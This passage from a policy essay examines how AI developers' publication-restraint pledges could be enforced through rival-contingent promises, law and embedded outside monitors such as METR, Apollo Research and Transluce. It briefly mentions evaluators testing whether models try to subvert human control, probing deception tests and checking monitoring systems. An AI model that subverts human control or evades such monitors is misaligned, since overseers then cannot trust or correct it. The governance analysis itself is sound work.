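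Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the old policy, among other achievements, with leading Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, because a public goal got many busy teams to cooperate. But the next safety levels would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to do that without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

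Karnofsky also thinks the original plan relied on a clear line that doesn't exist. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped while the risk was this uncertain would probably persuade nobody else to stop. He adds that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, although he accepts that it let people think the policy was binding.

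In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He also points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

Karnofsky may well be right that a lone pause would have achieved little, just as the government in the flood plain example is right to build dams once the houses exist. But employees, customers and legislators had over two years to act on Anthropic's promise, and those who did could not undo what they had done when the company changed its mind. Anthropic did not break its own rules, because it followed its procedure for amending them.

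There is little sign of a reputational penalty for Anthropic. Seven months after the rewrite, a leaked prospectus for its share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The company might have done even better with the old pledge, but any loss of goodwill was too small to stop its growth.

No version of the policy would have kept Anthropic from publishing a training method. The policy covers training, deployment and the theft of model weights, and mentions training methods mainly as something the company may redact from its public risk reports.

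### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old pledge partly with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If some competitors are about to build one, but Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them have good safety measures, it will delay as needed to match those measures. Anthropic promises no delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards, though it says it would strongly consider one.

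A publication pledge could take the same form, with each developer withholding a kind of method as long as every other company able to discover it does the same. No developer would then lose credit to a rival for a discovery it had withheld. Szilard's 1939 pact was such a promise, and it failed because one laboratory doubted the others.

The same doubt would arise in AI. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A developer can read a rival's papers, but it can't see what the rival has withheld or has told customers in private, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a developer watches four rivals and, each quarter, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding from a rumour that a given rival has defected. Its chance of going two years without a false alarm is 0.95³², or about 19%. If an outside verifier cut the risk to 1%, that chance would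 rise to about 72%.

A developer that wants to publish also has a reason to believe rumours that a rival has defected. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, partly addressed this problem. A company could go ahead because others were doing so, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. A publication pledge could similarly require a developer to announce its plans 30 days before it publishes and to include its evidence of the defection, so that the rival has time to reply.

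### The Accord and the pacing proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from those responsible for all three. On 3 December, the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first board reviews and standards for the controls are to follow in January.

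The Accord, as Mascellino describes it, includes no promise about publication. Even if a company added one, the Accord would meet few of the five tests for an outside device.

1. A company can withdraw alone, because the agreement creates no legal requirements.
2. Outsiders might not see a breach, since the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.
3. There is no penalty even for missing the December deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.
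4. Nobody has a right to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Basu.
5. It covers six large American companies, which is a real improvement on a pledge by one. It leaves out Chinese developers, some of which publish the weights of very capable models.

The auditors are the most useful part, because a company that made a separate publication pledge could ask them to check whether it kept that pledge and to publish the result.

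Other proposals would slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. IFP, a Washington think tank, considers "pacing" too vague and proposes making it an if-then rule. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to the wider use of existing models.

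On 30 November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

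These steps are better evidence of sincerity than a statement of principle, because Anthropic gives something up by taking them. But the company can cancel them at any time, and they don't bind its rivals. Investors did not seem worried: Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

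A law with Amodei's five elements would do much better on the tests, because it would cover every large American developer and give someone the power to enforce it. But a speed limit on research wouldn't restrict publication. A developer could obey the waiting period and publish its new training method the next day, and a foreign rival with no waiting period could use it at once. A pacing law therefore also needs a rule on publication, or it may lose part of the time it was meant to gain.

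OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal the same day, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A single number makes a clear trigger, but perplexity would be a poor guide to which papers a company should withhold, because predicting text well isn't the same as being dangerous.

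### How law can harden a pledge

A legislature can turn a voluntary pledge into a duty without writing the pledge itself. Four existing laws do this to some extent.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | When a pledge becomes enforceable | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | When a misleading statement matters to consumers | Usually none for a first violation, but large sums for breaking a later order |
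| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | When a large developer puts it in its required safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | When a company relies on the code to show that it obeys the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

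In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission used consumer law against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses that had promised not to share customers' data. Gateway had changed its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. The commission treated this as unfair and deceptive, even though Gateway had published the new policy. By the same logic, an AI developer could not apply a weaker pledge to methods it was already withholding. But Gateway had to give up only the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The commission would also have to show that an AI company's customers cared about its publication policy when they bought its services, and few probably did.

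Private lawsuits face similar trouble. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though those statements had not led him to buy its shoes. Two years later, the state's voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, its shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, but they would have no loss to claim if breaking the promise raised the share price.

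SB 53 is a better fit. It applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. Under the law, deployment includes offering a model for others to copy or modify, so a framework's conditions for deployment can cover the release of weights. The law doesn't require a promise about papers, but a developer could add one voluntarily, and the attorney general could then enforce it. The developer might object that a fine for publishing violates the First Amendment, but *Cohen v. Cowles Media* suggests that courts can hold speakers to promises they chose to make.

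A company can easily avoid enforcement under SB 53 in two ways. First, the law lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer could delete its publication pledge, release the method the next day and explain the change weeks later. Second, it could keep the pledge in a document other than the framework. Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California can't automatically enforce a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law does forbid materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might apply to a developer that secretly broke a promise it was still advertising.

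The fine is also far too small. In the reputational bond example, the developer gained $200 million by publishing, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every breach. The RAISE Act has the same weakness. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but New York dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to California's.

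European fines could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code of practice, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. Signatories may put a model on the European market only if they judge its risks acceptable. This rule covers published weights as well as paid access. But the code requires signatories to protect unreleased weights only until they delete or publish them, and it does not require them to withhold a training method. A company can also leave the code and try to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

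Congress might still override the state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Stricter enforcement could also weaken the pledges. If a company faces a fine for breaking its own framework but none for writing a vague one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Legislators could prevent that by specifying what every framework must contain, including a section on publication with a trigger and an outside judge. They could also borrow from the Gateway case and provide that changes to a framework never apply to material the company is already withholding.

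## Can independent monitors check what a developer publishes and withholds?

A publication pledge needs someone outside the company who can check whether the company is keeping it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, with access to unreleased models and internal records. These evaluators study whether the models are dangerous, and none has announced plans to check whether a developer withholds the research it promised to withhold. A monitor with that task would have to negotiate the same terms, including what it may see and publish, who pays it, and who can dismiss it.

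### The monitor's three jobs

1. Before any trigger occurs, the monitor agrees with the developer on what the developer may not publish, and keeps a dated copy of the list.
2. It watches the channels through which that material could leave the company, including papers, code, talks, staff who change jobs and business partners.
3. It reads what the developer withholds and confirms that the material is dangerous, and not merely valuable or embarrassing.

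Checking papers, code and talks is mostly routine. The developer sends the monitor each manuscript, code release and set of slides a week in advance, and the monitor compares them with the list. Staff and partners are harder to monitor. A monitor can read the contracts under which a developer shares files with a customer, and it can remind departing researchers which methods they may not discuss, but informal conversations leave no record. The monitor would have to rely on employees to report such leaks, so they need a confidential way to reach it without going through their managers.

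To confirm that a finding is dangerous, the monitor needs enough expertise and computing power to repeat the developer's tests. It also has to judge how much publication would add to what outsiders can already do. A method that triples a model's skill at planning attacks is worth withholding if nothing similar is public, but an unflattering comparison with a rival's model is not.

### Why too much secrecy is hard to notice

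Rivals and journalists will quickly notice if a developer publishes a forbidden paper, but they can't see a harmless one that it withholds. Selective disclosure is also hard to detect, because outsiders may see a true statement without knowing what the developer left out.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less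 than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a promise to restrict publication had depended on that threshold, Anthropic and METR could have disagreed about whether the promise was in force, and the public would not have known.

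A monitor can look for excessive secrecy by sampling. Suppose a developer withholds 200 papers in a year, and 20 of them are merely embarrassing. If the monitor reads 15 of the 200 at random, its chance of finding at least one of the 20 is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 166/186) ≈ 81%.

If the monitor reads 30 withheld papers, the chance is about 97%. But sampling works only if the list of withheld papers is complete, and a developer could leave the embarrassing ones off. The monitor should therefore compare the list with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as logs of who used computing power, how much they used, and for which project.

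METR has already done a little of this checking. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed a version of an earlier Anthropic risk report that included five passages the company had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR was assessing risk, but the same access would let a monitor judge whether the company had good reason to remove the passages.

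### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what this independence should involve in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose the terms of their access, and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own evaluators or have other significant business ties with them.

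In private, both companies asked for much more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators would take one laboratory's secrets to another. The parties discussed having laboratory staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

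Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large.

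The companies' fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who knows a valuable training method could be worth a lot to a competitor. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For a publication monitor, the overlap would be almost complete, because it would be examining only material that the company keeps secret.

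Banning monitors from working at two laboratories would also make some publication pledges harder to enforce. If a developer promises to withhold a method until a rival has an equivalent one, someone has to compare the two. A monitoring organisation could keep a separate team at each company and have a small panel compare the teams' sealed summaries. The panel would still know a lot, but far fewer people would know more than one company's secrets.

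### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

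The terms on publication are fairly generous. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes these terms from Anthropic's announcement.

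Three weeks later, METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic, with much broader redactions. The study estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. They received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

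METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions freely, and they listed which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. The study began two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

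Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is almost exactly the purpose of publication restraint, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors, and a reader can't tell which motive led to any particular redaction. METR could have helped by stating, for each important redaction, whether publication would have been dangerous, valuable to rivals, or both.

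In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with them, and that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR's willingness to dispute the early-warning threshold in public is evidence that it isn't too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR reviews Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas bank examiners are there by law and the bank can't expel them.

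Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids this conflict of interest by refusing payment, but a publication monitor would have to stay for years, and few nonprofits could afford to supply one free to every large developer. A levy on all the developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would be more reliable.

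### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce said that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short.

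| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
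| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring systems to follow | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A publication monitor could hardly work under this rule, because an employee's word might be the only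 evidence that a manager had described a forbidden method to a customer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms for an independent monitor. Transluce's staff take no money from OpenAI, which pays for computing and supplies devices and a workspace for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each person involved. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

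The ban on discussing internal models would be the biggest obstacle for a publication monitor, because a model that a company judges too dangerous to release stays internal. If Transluce found that such a model had crossed a threshold, it could tell the board committee, which is part of OpenAI's own governance, but not the public. Nobody outside OpenAI and Transluce would learn that a promised restriction should have begun.

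OpenAI can also decline to invite back an assessor it dislikes. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the two organisations have agreed only that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. An assessor that hopes to return has some reason to be gentle in its first report. A publication monitor should have a fixed term of several years, and an outside body should appoint its successor.

### Government monitors

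A developer can't dismiss a government monitor so easily. The US testing centre (now CAISSI, formerly CAISI) already examines unreleased models under its agreements with developers, and it could check a list of restricted methods during the same visits. However, it reportedly stopped publishing reports in June 2026. If its findings stay inside the government, outsiders can't tell whether a test has triggered a developer's promise, and a developer could call a worrying result reassuring with little risk of being contradicted.

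This problem is worse because the centre's staff report informally to a White House office, as PBS News described in November. A White House that wants American companies to release open models might prefer not to hear that one of them should withhold its weights. It might also want to keep an embarrassing finding quiet. The centre's staff could do careful work and still have no say over who hears about it.

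A foreign government could provide a second opinion, but it can't compel the access it needs. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested models before their public release. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several new models, which the White House had reportedly asked them not to share with the institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a senior US official who told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A pledge that relied on the institute's tests would therefore need the clause in the earlier draft pledge that treats failure to submit a model as a trigger. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the restriction because the White House had asked it to delay submitting the model.

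### Restraint against accountability

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their conclusions. The main reason is that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether people could lose control of an AI system. Cotra also argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that if evaluators published only their conclusions, the public would have to trust judgements that other experts might dispute. If evaluators publish their evidence, rival companies can copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry can join the argument, and everyone can see which evaluators are good.

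Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave out some trade secrets. Publication restraint is harder to monitor openly, because the evidence that a method is dangerous may be enough for readers to learn the method. A monitor would commit the breach it was supposed to prevent if it published everything it relied on, but if it published only "we are satisfied", it would be asking for the kind of trust Cotra warns against.

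A partial solution is to give different people different amounts of information. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to be open with the public except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They said they should share fuller details with trusted actors such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) gives the example of computer security. A company could tell the public whether its defences are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government exactly what those defences are.

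A monitor can seal its reasons for approving each restriction and publish them once the restriction ends. After a few years, outsiders could count how often it had approved secrecy for findings that turned out to be harmless. That record would arrive too late to correct the early decisions, but the monitor would have an incentive to write good reasons if it expected people to read them.

Sharing withheld methods with a monitor gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had searched its systems for weaknesses in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A monitor that stored several companies' withheld methods would be a far more attractive target. It should instead read them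 on the developers' own machines and take away only its notes and a fingerprint of each document.

### One finding and four audiences

Suppose a developer finds that a short extra round of training, costing about $50,000, raises a model's score on a fixed set of weapon-related planning tasks from 20% to 65%. Its pledge restricts publication once the score reaches 60%. The method also works on models that anyone can download, so publishing it would make the ability available to many small groups. The monitor repeats the test, gets 63% and confirms that the restriction applies. It could then give each audience different information.

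| Audience | What they learn | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| The public | In its quarterly report, the monitor says that the developer is withholding nine items, that it agrees about eight, and that the ninth should be published | The subject of each dangerous item |
| A regulator | The method, the test results, the cost and who knows about it | Nothing, but officials read the method at the developer's office |
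| Rival developers | Cheap further training can produce a dangerous ability, and there is a test they can run on their own models | The training data and procedure |
| Vetted researchers | They can question the finished model through a monitored connection and see the full test | The weights, the training data and the procedure |

Announcing nine items together makes it harder for a reader to guess when a particular discovery happened. Georgy Flerov inferred that there was an American bomb project from a sudden stop in publication, and announcing each finding separately would make such inferences even easier. A quarterly report still shows whether the developer is withholding more than it used to, and the disagreement over the ninth item puts some pressure on the company to publish it.

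The warning to rivals is the riskiest disclosure. Rivals need it because one of them could publish the same method without realising what it does, as the Berkeley physicists did with neptunium in 1940. But they also learn from it that there is a cheap method to look for. The monitor could send the warning only to companies that have accepted the same restriction. Belfield suggests that companies pass sensitive information through a third party or a government, which also makes competition law problems less likely.

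The vetted researchers are there to find out whether the danger is real. They might discover that a high score on the planning tasks doesn't help a novice do anything in a laboratory, much as government scientists found that an existing antitoxin worked against the supposedly new botulinum toxin. The monitor could then end the restriction early. The regulator might want to use the method for military purposes, so the agreement should let it see the method only to assess the danger and plan defences.

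### Checking limits on research between countries

A monitor inside American companies can't tell whether a Chinese laboratory has made the same discovery. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current techniques, has drafted a treaty that would cover both countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the most dangerous research, so developers would have much less to withhold.

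The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². These limits are very strict. California's SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ to train. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to the data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

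The draft treaty also restricts research on training methods, because better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power. Research on anything that would make the treaty harder to verify is restricted too. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and would enforce them through national laws and several kinds of checking.

Limits on research are much harder to verify than limits on chips. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and depends on a few suppliers, so governments have several ways to find it. A researcher may need only a small computer to test a new idea. To find forbidden research, inspectors might have to read laboratory notes, question scientists and rely on informers. The boundary between forbidden and ordinary machine learning would often be unclear, so honest researchers would have reason to avoid any work close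 to it.

Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that the agreement would create some new routes to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. The treaty's executive council would start with only the American and Chinese governments as members, and its designers want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Those two governments would decide which ideas are too dangerous to study, and they could be tempted to include ideas that merely threaten them. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks. Their argument is strong for anyone who accepts that estimate, but they concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

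An agreement that covered only publication would need much less intrusion. The two governments could name a few kinds of method that their companies must not release, and each could read what the other's companies put online. If a suspicious paper or set of weights appeared, a joint panel of scientists could examine it. The agreement would leave both countries free to use the methods in secret, and it would not catch a private transfer to a friendly government. But it would keep the methods from the many smaller groups that could use them only if someone else published them.
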